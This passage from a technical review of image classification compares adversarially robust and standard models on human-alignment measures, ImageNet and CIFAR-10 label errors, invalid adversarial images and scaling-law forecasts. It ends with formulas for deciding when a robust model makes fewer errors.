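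$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here c_obs is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. If a person and a model are each right on 80% of images, then by chance both would be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so c_exp is 0.68. If c_obs is 0.84, their error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5.

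Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, applied this measure to distorted pictures. Clear pictures produce too few errors to compare, and when pictures are so distorted that people can only guess, their errors contain little information. The researchers therefore ranked 65 combinations of distortion and strength by how much each lowered human accuracy, then compared people and models at similar levels of difficulty. People did significantly better than chance in 54 of the 65 combinations.

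Models that learn from images and text together were the most consistently similar to people, but people's errors agreed with each other's more than they agreed with any model's. When a person and a model both mislabelled a mildly distorted picture, some models chose the same wrong label almost as often as another person would. People and models differed more in which pictures they got wrong. The paper's abstract and introduction give opposite orders for how convolutional networks compare with transformers.

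As models become more accurate, they may agree more with people about the label while relying on different parts of the image to reach it. For the accuracy gap, the regions and patterns a model uses matter more than its agreement with people, because two observers can give the same label for different reasons. The evidence for a growing difference is also strongest for these regions and patterns, but importance maps only identify regions and can't show how much of a model's accuracy came from signals invisible to people.

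### Where attacks change the picture

If the changes that alter a model's answer affect the regions that matter to people, a successful attack is more likely to make the object harder for people to recognise too. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) examined where such changes fall, using 283 models and 1,000 ImageNet images, each from a different class. They searched for the smallest change, in ℓ2 length, that would alter each model's answer, then compared its location with the ClickMe map.

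More accurate models took larger changes to fool, with a rank correlation of 0.70 between accuracy and the average size of the smallest successful attack. But the attacks also matched the human maps of important regions less well as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.53. The correlation between attacks and human maps was 0.38 for MixNet-L, a network with 79.0% accuracy, and −0.15 for a giant transformer with 89.6% accuracy. The negative value means that attacks on the transformer tended to fall outside the regions people considered important.

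The first result is only limited evidence that ordinary progress is already making models robust. Fooling the giant transformer took changes about as large, on average, as fooling adversarially trained ResNet-50s, even though the transformer was about 22 points more accurate. But the search took only three gradient steps for each attack size, and a stronger attack might succeed with smaller changes. The average size is also a poor measure of robust accuracy, because a model can withstand large changes to some images and fail after tiny changes to others.

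Adversarially trained models were a partial exception to the general pattern. Attacks had to make large changes to fool them, and those changes matched human maps moderately well, but the models' accuracy was low. Even for these models, attacks changed the surroundings at least as much as the object. This fits the evidence from tests with changed backgrounds, where adversarial training often left models dependent on the scene.

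*Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, a later version of this work by Feng, Linsley and colleagues for a 2025 conference workshop, reached similar conclusions. Adversarial training made the change needed to fool a model larger and more consistent with human maps, but lowered accuracy on ImageNet.

### Pictures made with robust models

Gradients provide further evidence that adversarial training restores some alignment with human vision. Tsipras and colleagues displayed the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel as an image. For a standard model the image looks like noise, but for a robust one it follows the edges and parts of the object, so a person can often see what the model is responding to.

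Adversarial training penalises sensitivity to scattered small changes, so it would remove much of the noise from a model's gradient whether or not the model recognises objects as people do. A readable gradient therefore doesn't prove that the model's vision is like a person's. A stronger test is to use a robust model to design a picture and see whether the picture affects people as the model predicts.

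Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, used robust models to make images that changed people's judgments of what they saw. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex*, found that images designed with robust models controlled neural activity in monkeys more strongly than images designed with standard models. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) review several experiments of this kind in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*.

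Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested which differences between images a model is insensitive to in *Model Metamers Reveal Divergent Invariances Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. A metamer is a picture that produces nearly the same internal response in a model as a natural photograph, although its pixels may be very different. If people recognise the metamer as the same object, they and the model are insensitive to similar differences. By this test, the images that Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt from a standard model's features show that the model was insensitive to differences that are obvious to people.

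In these experiments too, effects carried over from robust models to people, but Feather and colleagues also found that each model is insensitive to some differences that affect other models. How well people recognised one model's metamers closely tracked how well other models did. A metamer recognisable only to the model it was made for was therefore likely to be unrecognisable to people.

These results show that robust models and people share some sensitivities, but not that they draw the same boundaries between classes. Gaziv and colleagues' method can succeed if a person and a model agree about the changes it makes, such as adding the outline of a beak, even if they disagree about many other pictures.

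### Scores on many measures at once

In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) examined whether robustness and human alignment usually go together across a large and varied set of models. They tested 118 models on 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, which includes comparisons with brain recordings and human behaviour as well as ordinary computer-vision tasks. They measured robust accuracy on ImageNet with AutoAttack, at ℓ∞ budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255. They chose budgets much smaller than the leaderboard's 4/255 to keep most models from falling to zero accuracy, which would make comparison impossible.

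Average scores predicted robust accuracy poorly. The average over comparisons with brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy, and the average for computer-vision tasks explained at most 27%. The average for human behaviour explained 7.1% at the smallest perturbation budget and was not significantly related to robust accuracy at the other two.

The averages concealed large differences between benchmarks. Robust accuracy was most strongly related to:

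- How well a model predicted responses in V1 and V2, two early areas of the visual system, to pictures of natural textures.
- How often a model followed the shape instead of the texture in cue-conflict images.

Many of the behavioural scores were negatively related to robustness at the two larger budgets. The paper's conclusion describes the strongest benchmarks as measuring a preference for texture over shape, but the cue-conflict scores are higher for models that follow shape. These scores therefore agree with the earlier evidence that robust models follow shape more often.

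The negative relationship is a problem for the idea that adversarial training makes models behave more like people. This may be because many behavioural tests give higher scores to models that recognise objects correctly, and robust models are worse at this. They would then score lower even if they used more human-like signals.

The correlations also depend on which models were sampled. At a budget of 1/255, most standard models keep little accuracy, so if only a few of the 118 models were adversarially trained, those few could largely determine the result. With 106 benchmarks, some correlations will look strong by chance.

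Hoak and colleagues had to leave out seven models with a first layer that imitates V1, because AutoAttack couldn't run properly on them. An earlier paper had reported that this layer made models more robust. The failure suggests that the layer may instead have made gradients hard for attacks to use. If so, part of the apparent link between brain-like design and robustness came from weak attacks.

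### Pictures that divide robust models

Reznik and colleagues tested alignment using pictures on which robust models disagree. They started with four models trained against ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255: two convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L). Their standard accuracy on ImageNet ranged from 71.0% to 79.7%, and their robust accuracy from 42.2% to 62.3%.

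The researchers made each picture as follows:

1. Choose two of the models and two classes, such as "lion" for the first model and "race car" for the second.
2. Give a fixed image generator 128 random numbers and a mixture of the two classes. The generator turns these into a picture.
3. Calculate the probability that each model assigns to its own class.
4. Change the generator's inputs, keep the changes that raise both probabilities, and repeat.

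In symbols, the search minimises

$$-\log f_1(A\mid x) - \log f_2(B\mid x)$$

where f₁ and f₂ are the models' class probabilities for picture x, and A and B are the chosen classes. The total is close to zero only if each model is almost certain of its own class. The search used no gradients, so a model couldn't appear aligned merely because its gradients were hard to follow.

An earlier version of the method changed pixels directly. When it set two robust models against each other, people often couldn't recognise anything in the resulting images. The later version used an image generator, which produced object-like forms, though some were ambiguous.

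Six pairs of models, eight classes and three pictures for each combination gave 1,008 pictures. Sixty people judged 168 each, so every picture received ten judgments. For each picture, they chose between the two classes and reported whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

On pictures designed to make it disagree with another model, each of the four models agreed with people about half the time: 51.3% for ResNet-101, 50.8% for ConvNeXt-L, 49.3% for Swin-L and 48.6% for ViT-B. The majority answer among nine people correctly predicted a tenth person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

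The comparison makes the models look worse than the data justify. On each of these pictures, the two models give opposite answers and a person has to choose one of the two answers, so exactly one model matches each response. The average for the pair is therefore 50% whatever people choose. Each model appears in three of the six pairs, so the average over all four models must also be 50%, as it is in the figures above.

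An individual model could still have scored much higher. Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one model's predictions, with a realistic amount of disagreement. That model matched the simulated people's choices 85.5% to 87.9% of the time, and the models paired with it would have scored correspondingly low. So the experiment shows that none of the four models was clearly closer to people than the others, but the result would be the same whether all four were fairly close to people or all far away.

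The same limit applies to the clearest cases. The models scored between 45.3% and 54.5% on pictures that all ten people labelled alike, and between 48.0% and 52.6% when people said they were certain. These results rule out one model being much better on easy pictures, but the average was again fixed in advance. A score that also used the confidence of people and models showed a weak positive relationship for the two convolutional networks.

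Pictures made for other pairs of models provide better evidence, because a model's average isn't fixed on pictures it wasn't used to make. On these, the four models agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Reznik and colleagues then tested 17 more robust models on all 1,008 pictures. Their agreement with people ranged from 60.7% to 73.2% and averaged 67.3%, which is 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0) below the 81.3% agreement between two people. The models also agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time.

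This is good evidence that robust models differ from people, though the size of the difference is specific to these pictures. The search was for pictures on which robust models disagree, and other robust models may have similar weaknesses on them. Nobody searched for pictures on which people disagree. A picture designed to make two particular people disagree might also make other people disagree, but finding one would require far more judgments than a person can give.

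Greater robustness did not make the models agree more with people. Among the 17 additional models, neither standard accuracy nor robust accuracy had a significant relationship with human agreement. With only 17 models and standard accuracies between about 70% and 80%, a moderate relationship could have gone undetected. Among the original four models, ResNet-101 was the least robust and Swin-L the most, yet ResNet-101 agreed with people significantly more on pictures made for other pairs.

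The study tested 21 robust models and no standard ones, so it can't show whether adversarial training made the models more or less like people. On the same pictures, a standard ResNet-101 might have agreed with people 55% of the time, or 75%. The pictures and responses are public, so other researchers could run this comparison without recruiting anyone.

*Controversial Stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) compared robust and standard models trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using images that the two kinds of model classified differently. Reznik and colleagues report that people tended to agree with the robust model. Adversarial training can therefore improve a model's alignment with people and still leave it well below the agreement between people. No one has yet used this method to test whether the same is true of modern ImageNet models.

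The match may also be incomplete because the generated pictures lie far outside the budget around any training photograph, where adversarial training does not directly constrain the class boundaries. Reznik and colleagues suggest that models which learn what images of each class look like, and not just how to assign labels, might do better on these pictures. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, such models predicted people's judgments better than ordinary classifiers did, but nobody has tested this for ImageNet with pictures of this kind.

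### Training models on human importance maps

Harmonised training aims directly at human alignment. It adds a term to the ordinary loss that penalises differences between the model's importance map and the human one. Fel and colleagues used this loss:

$$\lambda_1\sum_i \Big\| \big(z(P_i(g))\big)^+ - \big(z(P_i(\phi))\big)^+ \Big\|_2 + L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_2\sum_j\theta_j^2$$

Here g is the model's map, φ is the human map and L_CE is the cross-entropy loss. P_i shrinks both maps to several sizes, so that the loss compares large regions as well as small details. The function z rescales each map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the plus sign keeps only the parts above the mean. The model's map therefore has to match the human map in which regions matter most, but not in the strength of the response. The last term discourages large weights. The great majority of training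 images have no human map, and for these the program uses only the ordinary classification loss.

Harmonised training raised the human alignment of a vision transformer from 28.7% to 72.6%, while its ImageNet accuracy rose by about 4 points. VGG16 and ResNet-50, two convolutional networks, improved similarly. The human test maps came from different images than the training maps, but players made both in the same game, so a high score partly measures how well the training worked. Clicktionary and the timed animal test are more independent, and harmonised models came closer to people on both. Linsley and colleagues reported that harmonised models also predicted the recordings from monkeys better.

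The harmonised transformer reached 75.7% accuracy, up from about 72% for its standard version. But other researchers have trained transformers on ImageNet to 80% or more with better recipes, so the human maps may have made up for weaknesses in training that a better recipe would also have fixed.

In the 2023 study by Linsley and colleagues, 14 harmonised models had accuracies between 69.3% and 78.6%. Varying the weight on human maps gives some idea of how much accuracy is lost. For MaxViT Tiny, a small network that combines convolution with a transformer, increasing the weight from 1 to 10 raised human alignment from 45.3% to 59.0% and lowered accuracy from 78.6% to 78.1%. This loss is small compared with the accuracy gaps of most robust models, though the harmonised models were well below the best accuracy on ImageNet.

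Harmonised models also seemed more resistant to attack. Fooling a harmonised ResNet-50 took an average change of ℓ2 length 14.69, compared with 23.95 for an adversarially trained one, but the harmonised model was about 14 points more accurate. Attacks on harmonised models changed the regions people consider important more than attacks on any other models did. In one example, the attack distorted only a monkey's face.

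This second result follows partly from the training method, because harmonised training shapes the model's gradients to match human maps and the attack follows those gradients. The apparent robustness may have a similar cause, since an attack with three gradient steps can fail when the gradients no longer lead to the model's weak points. The same general pattern held across models under an ℓ∞ attack and, in a very small trial, under a slower and stronger one. But comparing harmonised models with the robust ones on the leaderboard would require a test with AutoAttack at a fixed budget.

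Researchers have tried other ways to bring models closer to people, such as AligNet, which fits models to human judgments of how similar pictures are. Fel's thesis covers networks whose output can't change by more than their input does. This limit makes a network more robust by design, and Fel reports that such networks also tend to have importance maps closer to those of people. The link between robustness and human-like maps is therefore not specific to adversarial training.

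Harmonised training is evidence that networks, at least of this size, can rely on the image regions people use without losing ImageNet accuracy. It is weaker evidence about the trade-off between standard and robust accuracy. Harmonised models did not lose accuracy, even though their maps depend much less on context. The accuracy that robust models lose is therefore more likely to come from patterns within the object, which harmonised models can still use, than from backgrounds and other regions that people ignore.

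## Errors in the test labels and in the attacked images

Standard and robust accuracy both measure how often a model's answer matches a stored label. If the label is wrong, a model can lose a point for a correct answer or gain one for a mistake. Robust accuracy has a further weakness, because it is calculated as if an attack within the budget never changes what the picture shows.

### How ImageNet got its labels

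ImageNet's creators searched the internet for pictures of a given class and asked annotators whether that class was present in each one. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, describe three kinds of fault that this left in the validation images:

- Many pictures show several objects but have only one label. A picture labelled "hammer" also shows a screwdriver and a power drill.
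- Annotators judged one proposed class at a time, so they accepted labels that looked plausible in isolation. A feather boa became a "quill", and a school bus became a "passenger car".
- Some classes are practically duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", or "laptop" and "notebook".

To correct these faults, the researchers collected candidate labels from six models and added the original label. They kept the original label where all six models agreed with it. Five people then judged each of the other 24,889 images, with up to eight candidate labels side by side. The researchers dropped 3,163 images, about 6% of the total, because no candidate was good enough. The new labels, called ReaL, cover the remaining 46,837. A model's ReaL accuracy is the share of those images for which its first choice is among the accepted labels.

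The original ImageNet labels score 90.0% on this measure. BiT-L, a standard model with 87.6% accuracy on those labels, scores 90.5%, so it matches people's considered judgments slightly better than the labels do.

The latest full audit found more errors. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel the whole validation set, with suggestions from models. They report that about 12% of the original labels are wrong. By their counts, this includes 3.8% of images with no object from any ImageNet class and 8.3% where a correct class exists but the original label is a different one. A third of the images have more than one valid label, compared with 14.9% in ReaL. The share of images with multiple labels depends on how hard annotators look. The team first asked them to label every visible object, then only objects that stand out at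 first sight. The annotators were not wildlife experts, and a second round of checks is still under way.

Label errors are more common among the images that models get wrong. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports that nearly half of the remaining "mistakes" of a few top models were not mistakes, although human reviewers found 40% obviously wrong. ImageNet-Hard is a test set of images that are difficult for models, half of them from ImageNet. According to *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), the ReaL raters had accepted none of the proposed classes for 39% of the ImageNet-Hard images they had seen, and at least a third of the whole set has a wrong label.

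### How accurate people are

In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) trained five people to label images using all 1,000 classes and scored them against new labels that allow several correct answers. Only the latest models of 2020 matched the best of the five. On the 590 object classes, people were 4 points more accurate than the best model, and 10 points more accurate on ImageNetV2, a newer test set collected in a similar way. The models must therefore have been more accurate on the other classes, which are mostly animals.

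Human accuracy also varies a lot with the person and their training. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reported error rates of 5.1% for one annotator and 12.0% for another, with five guesses allowed per image.

Beyer and colleagues note that the original labels for animals draw indirectly on expert websites, so for most animal classes the label isn't simply what a person would say on seeing the picture. A robust model that ignores the faint marking that distinguishes two snake species therefore loses real accuracy. The label for a picture of a desk with a computer on it depends more on which search term happened to find it.

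### Scoring by predicting a labelling habit

A model can learn these accidents. Suppose a picture shows a desktop computer, a monitor and a keyboard, all of which are ImageNet classes. Beyer and colleagues imagine a model that knows every correct label for each picture and picks one at random. On pictures originally labeled "desktop computer", it would match that label 29.9% of the time. Two of the strongest real models matched it 71.1% of the time. Across 253 similarly ambiguous classes, the leading models did better than random choice among the correct labels.

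Beyer and colleagues conclude that a significant part of the progress on ImageNet came from exploiting the labelling procedure. But comparing models with random choice is a harsh standard, because a person asked to name the main object in a picture wouldn't choose at random either, and the search term may often match the most prominent object.

In the 2026 audit, the most accurate model, EVA-02, scored 91.33% with the original labels and 91.38% with the new ones on the 48,114 images that had a valid class. The score barely changed even though 4,150 of those images had a wrong original label. EVA-02 matched the original label on about 43,940 images, but at most 42,570 of those matches can come from images where the original label was valid, so at least 1,370 were labels that the annotators had rejected. EVA-02 therefore repeated the wrong label on at least 33% of the mislabelled images, about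 as often as it gave a correct one.

Some of these answers may be confusions between similar classes, and sometimes the new label may be wrong. But the training images came from the same procedure, so a model can also learn to predict the labeling errors. Multimodal language models, which can label images without training on ImageNet's labels, gained 5 to 6 points from the correction, while models trained on those labels gained at most 1.2.

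### Robust models on corrected labels

If standard models gain accuracy from labelling habits and robust models don't, the accuracy gap between them should shrink on corrected labels. There seems to be no published measurement of this. Neither Beyer and colleagues nor Volkov and colleagues list an adversarially trained model in their main results. The corrected labels and many robust models are public, so testing this would need no new annotation.

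Standard models give some idea of what to expect. The table uses accuracies from Beyer and colleagues.

| Standard models compared | Gap on original labels | Gap on ReaL labels |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student and ResNeXt-101 | 9.2 points | 5.4 points |
| NASNet-A Large and VGG-16 | 9.3 points | 7.0 points |
| ResNet-50 and AlexNet | 19.7 points | 20.1 points |

The gap shrinks most between strong models. An extra point of ImageNet accuracy went with an extra 0.86 points on ReaL among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

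Bunzel puts the average gap between robust ImageNet models and standard models of the same architecture at 8.5 points. The middle row is the closest comparison, since its two models score 82.6% and 73.3% on the original labels. If robust models followed the same pattern, correcting the labels would remove about a quarter of the gap, or roughly two points. They may not, because adversarial training might remove the faint cues that reveal a labelling habit, and the gap would then shrink more. It might also remove cues that separate similar species, in which case correcting the labels would shrink the gap less.

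*Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) trained a network on ordinary and attacked images together and tested it with its settings for ordinary images. Training with one kind of ℓ∞ attack raised accuracy from 82.6% to 83.4% on the original labels and from 87.3% to 88.3% on ReaL. The gain was therefore at least as large on the better labels. But the network isn't meant to be robust with these settings, so the result is only weak evidence about the accuracy gap between robust and standard networks.

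Another rough test is to merge the classes until most of the arbitrary boundaries disappear. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) reports that a standard ResNet-50 gets 76.1% on ImageNet and a robust one gets 57.9%. On Restricted ImageNet, which has a few broad animal classes, they get 98.0% and 92.4%, so the gap falls from 18.2 points to 5.6. Some of the lost accuracy must be a real loss, even though the smaller gap might suggest that most of it came from fine distinctions. The robust model makes nearly four times as many errors as the standard one on the broad classes, compared with less than twice as many on the full set, and confusing a dog with a bird can't be blamed on an arbitrary boundary between labels.

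### When a small change alters the true label

Robust accuracy uses the original label for the attacked image too. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, study what happens when the attack makes that label wrong. For an image x with label y, they define the smallest change that gives it a different true label:

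$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}$$

Here 𝒪 is the label people would give, and ⊥ means they see no valid class. If the budget is larger than ε*(x), a model that predicts the same label everywhere within the budget must be wrong somewhere. Tramèr and colleagues call this excessive invariance.

A handwritten 3 with white strokes (value 1) on a black background (value 0) would become an 8 if two strokes were added on the left. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, an attacker can raise the missing strokes from 0 to 0.4 and lower the existing ones from 1 to 0.6. A person would then see a grey 8 whose left side is slightly darker than the rest. The correct label in the benchmark is still 3, so a model that is robust at this budget must classify the image as a 3, and classifying it as an 8 counts as an error.

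At a budget of 0.3, the strokes have values of 0.3 and 0.7, and the 8 is less convincing. At 8/255, the usual CIFAR-10 budget, the values are about 0.03 and 0.97, and the image still looks like a 3.

Tramèr and colleagues automated the idea on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, they looked for the closest training image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moved the digit towards it as far as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of these people agreed on a new label. All the evaluators agreed on 98 out of 100 unaltered digits.

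| Permitted change | Success, automated | Success, by hand | Standard model agrees with people | Adversarially trained model agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ 0.3 | 21% | 26% | 33% | 0% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4 | 37% | 88% | 51% | 16% |

The last two columns cover only images that people gave a new label. The adversarially trained model was trained with a budget of 0.3, so the second row tests it beyond what it was designed for. In the first row, it gave the old label or another wrong one every time.

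Proofs of robustness don't help, because they concern the original label, which may no longer be the one people would give. One published model was proven to keep the original label on at least 87% of test digits for every change up to 0.4. On the 100 automated attacks with that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-made attacks, it agreed with people 12% of the time, which is about chance.

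Tramèr and colleagues explain why such a model does well on ordinary digits by the narrowness of the dataset. MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up, so crude signals predict the class. For example, the number of bright pixels is fairly good evidence for an 8, and a change of 0.4 doesn't affect that number much. A model can use such signals to be accurate and robust on the test set without responding to the strokes that make a digit a 3 or an 8. Training on rotated and shifted digits made models agree with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation budgets still agreed less often than the standard model.

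These budgets are about ten times the 8/255 used for CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which models were robust to large changes. For photographs, they cite other work in which an ℓ∞ change of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images, and a change of 16/255 could make a cat look like a shower curtain. These changes are three and four times the leaderboard's budgets, respectively. Tramèr and colleagues also found that even models trained at MNIST budgets below 0.1 were more prone to excessive invariance than the standard model.

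The work on class separation measured large distances between CIFAR-10 images of different classes, but those distances don't rule out attacks that change what an image shows. An attacked image could look like a deer without matching any deer photograph in the dataset.

### A predicted limit on robust accuracy

Bartoldson and colleagues set out to study how far more computation could raise robust accuracy. They found evidence that the usual perturbation budget for CIFAR-10 is already large enough to create invalid adversarial images, which people no longer assign to their original label.

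They adversarially trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on generated images of varying number and quality. To the results they fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the model and its training set. For images as good as real CIFAR-10 pictures, one version is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. Lower-quality images raise the last term. Halving the first term takes about 18 times as many weights, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. The 0.48 remains however large N and D become. A second fit, a straight line, converts the loss to accuracy under attack:

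$$\text{accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

A loss of 0.48 gives 90%, which is the predicted plateau.

The law also helped them train better models. Their best has 366 million weights and was trained on 500 million images. It reached 93.68% standard accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, about three points above the previous robust accuracy record. Adjusted for the quality of those images, the formula gives a robust accuracy of 73% to 74%, so it worked well for a training set five times as large as those used to fit it.

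The plateau is much further away. An alternative formula fitted to the same kind of data has a last term of 0.52, which would put the plateau at 87% accuracy. The best generated images available at the time would have limited the plateau to about 84%. The linear relationship between loss and accuracy also has to hold well beyond the range in which anyone has tested it.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. Their fitted law levels off at almost exactly this accuracy, so the estimate would fall by several orders of magnitude if human performance were a few points lower or the plateau a few points higher. With perfect training images, the law predicts about 86% at 10²⁵ operations, a hundred-thousandth as many. The estimate also assumes today's architectures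 and training methods.

No later study seems to have tested the forecast directly. The highest robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has since risen to 75.3%, which is consistent with slow progress but far too low to show whether a plateau exists.

### How people did on the attacked images

To find out whether the plateau reflects a flaw in the attacks, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images that AutoAttack had made their best model misclassify. Three members of the team labelled all the attacked images and then the unaltered versions, marking each answer as low or high confidence. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images.

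If the three people got all 7,371 remaining images right, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. The claim that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their label comes from this figure. But people also mislabelled some of the unaltered copies, so not every human error means that the attack changed the picture. Average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on those copies, which implies that roughly 3 or 4 of the 9.5 points of error were there before any attack.

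A more direct count gives a smaller number, with 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, judged invalid. The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four observers labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, the model and most of the observers made the same wrong choice, so the attack had apparently added features of another class. The rest showed no clear object.

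The selection of images limits the estimate in both directions:

- Nobody labelled the 7,371 attacked images that the model got right. Some of them may look wrong to people too, which would raise the invalid share.
- Images that a model gets wrong are often difficult or mislabelled before any attack. Some of the 727 may have been unclear from the start, which would lower the share that the attack caused.

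Three colleagues who know the project are also a small and unusual sample. The study is good evidence that attacks at 8/255 can change what people see in CIFAR-10 images, and that this happens in more than a handful of cases, but it does not establish whether the true share is 4% or 12%. The close match between the 90% plateau and the 90% human score is weaker support than it looks, since each number could easily be off by several points.

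The share of invalid images may also depend on the model under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which images made by attacking robust networks misled people more than images made by attacking standard ones. If so, attacks on better robust models will produce more invalid images. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a lecture at which the audience saw two attacked images and a short list of classes, and chose the same wrong classes as the model. This fits the pattern, though two selected images are only anecdotal evidence.

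### How large the errors are beside the accuracy gap

On ImageNet, wrong and arbitrary labels could plausibly account for about two points of the matched gap, which averages 8.5 points. That estimate comes from standard models, and the true figure could be well above or below it.

On CIFAR-10, label errors can explain much less. The best standard model matches 99.5% of the test labels, so at most 0.5% of the labels can be errors that this model doesn't reproduce. Robust models trail their exactly matched standard counterparts by 7.9 points on average. For label errors to explain most of that gap, standard models would have to reproduce hundreds of wrong labels in the 10,000-image test set, which seems unlikely with only ten clearly distinct classes.

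Invalid images are a larger problem for robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues' best model misclassifies 26.3% of attacked images, and more than a quarter of those are invalid. Excluding these invalid images raises its robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. The model still misclassifies 1,902 attacked images in which, by the study's rule, the original class is recognisable.

Invalid images don't affect standard accuracy directly, because the pictures in that test aren't attacked, but they could lower it through training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that looks like either a dog or a horse after the kind of attack used in training. Adversarial training would teach the model to call that picture a horse with high confidence, and so to discount features that do distinguish dogs from horses. The researchers suggest removing such images from both training and the benchmark.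 If that raised standard accuracy, part of the accuracy gap would be due to the definition of a harmless change used in the attack.

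## Which measure suits which use

Faulty labels and invalid adversarial images make standard and robust accuracy less exact, but choosing a classifier still requires some measure. The right one depends on which images the classifier will receive and the consequences of its mistakes.

### What each measure rewards

| Measure | What it rewards | How the score can mislead | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
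| Standard accuracy | Matching the labels of ordinary test images | Models can learn backgrounds or labelling habits that the training and test sets share | Images from the same source as the test set, when nobody has a reason to attack |
| Robust accuracy | Staying right under the worst change within one budget | Models can obstruct the attack's search, or use shortcuts too strong for the attack to erase | Systems that expect attacks on most inputs, of about the tested kind |
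| Standard and robust accuracy as a pair | Doing well on both, with no fixed exchange rate | Developers can choose a weak attack, or a weak standard model for comparison | Choosing a model when attacks are possible but their frequency is uncertain |
| Accuracy under named shifts | Right answers in particular new conditions | Developers can choose favourable shifts or train on similar images | Conditions that the tests resemble |
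| Human alignment | Agreement with people on a named measure | Training on the measure raises it directly, and copying people's mistakes can count as success | Predicting human judgments or studying vision |
| Combined score | A high weighted average | The choice of weights can decide the winner, and one extreme result can outweigh several poor ones | Making a shortlist, with weights chosen for a stated use |

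The shifts need to be named because a robust model can do better than a standard one on some, such as silhouettes, and much worse on others, such as low contrast.

Reznik and colleagues found no significant relationship between robust accuracy and agreement with people, so measuring human alignment cannot replace testing a model under attack.

### When a robust model makes fewer errors

Which of two models makes fewer errors depends on q, the share of inputs that attackers alter. Suppose a standard CIFAR-10 model has 96.0% standard accuracy and is always wrong under attack, while a robust model has 93.6% standard and 75.3% robust accuracy. Their error rates are:

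$$E_{\text{std}} = 0.040\,(1-q) + 1.000\,q \qquad E_{\text{rob}} = 0.064\,(1-q) + 0.247\,q$$

The robust model makes 2.4 more errors per hundred ordinary images and 75.3 fewer per hundred attacked ones. It makes fewer errors overall when

$$0.753\,q > 0.024\,(1-q), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q > \frac{0.024}{0.777} \approx 3.1\%$$

If attackers alter 500 of 10,000 images, for example, the standard model makes 880 errors and the robust one about 730.

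The 96.0% is the score of a WideResNet-28-10, but the robust model is a much larger WideResNet-94-16, for which Bunzel found no published standard accuracy. Someone free to deploy any model would compare the robust model with the best standard one, which scores 99.5%, and the break-even share would rise to 7.3%. With the best standard models and the most robust models in Bunzel's study, the break-even share is about 16% on ImageNet and 32% on CIFAR-100. The newer billion-weight model lowers the ImageNet figure to about 9%.

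**Unequal costs.** Let g be the standard accuracy that the robust model gives up, b its advantage under attack, and k the cost of an error on an attacked image relative to one on an ordinary image. The robust model is then cheaper when

$$\frac{q}{1-q} > \frac{g}{k\,b}$$

In the original example, the break-even share falls to 0.32% if errors under attack are ten times as harmful as ordinary errors, and rises to 24% if they are a tenth as harmful. The first case might apply to a filter for banned pictures if its ordinary mistakes only send harmless pictures to a human reviewer. The formula gives all ordinary errors the same weight, although a robust model's extra errors may occur mostly in a few classes.

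**Weaker and stronger attacks.** An attacker who can't see the model's weights may fool the standard model less often. If the standard model classified 60% of attacked images correctly and the robust model 90%, the break-even share would be 7.4%. If the robust model were only one point better under attack, the break-even share would be 71%, and if it were no better, it would never be the better choice. Attacks beyond the budget can also shrink the robust model's advantage. If they lowered its accuracy to 20% while the standard model's stayed at zero, the break-even share would be about 11%.

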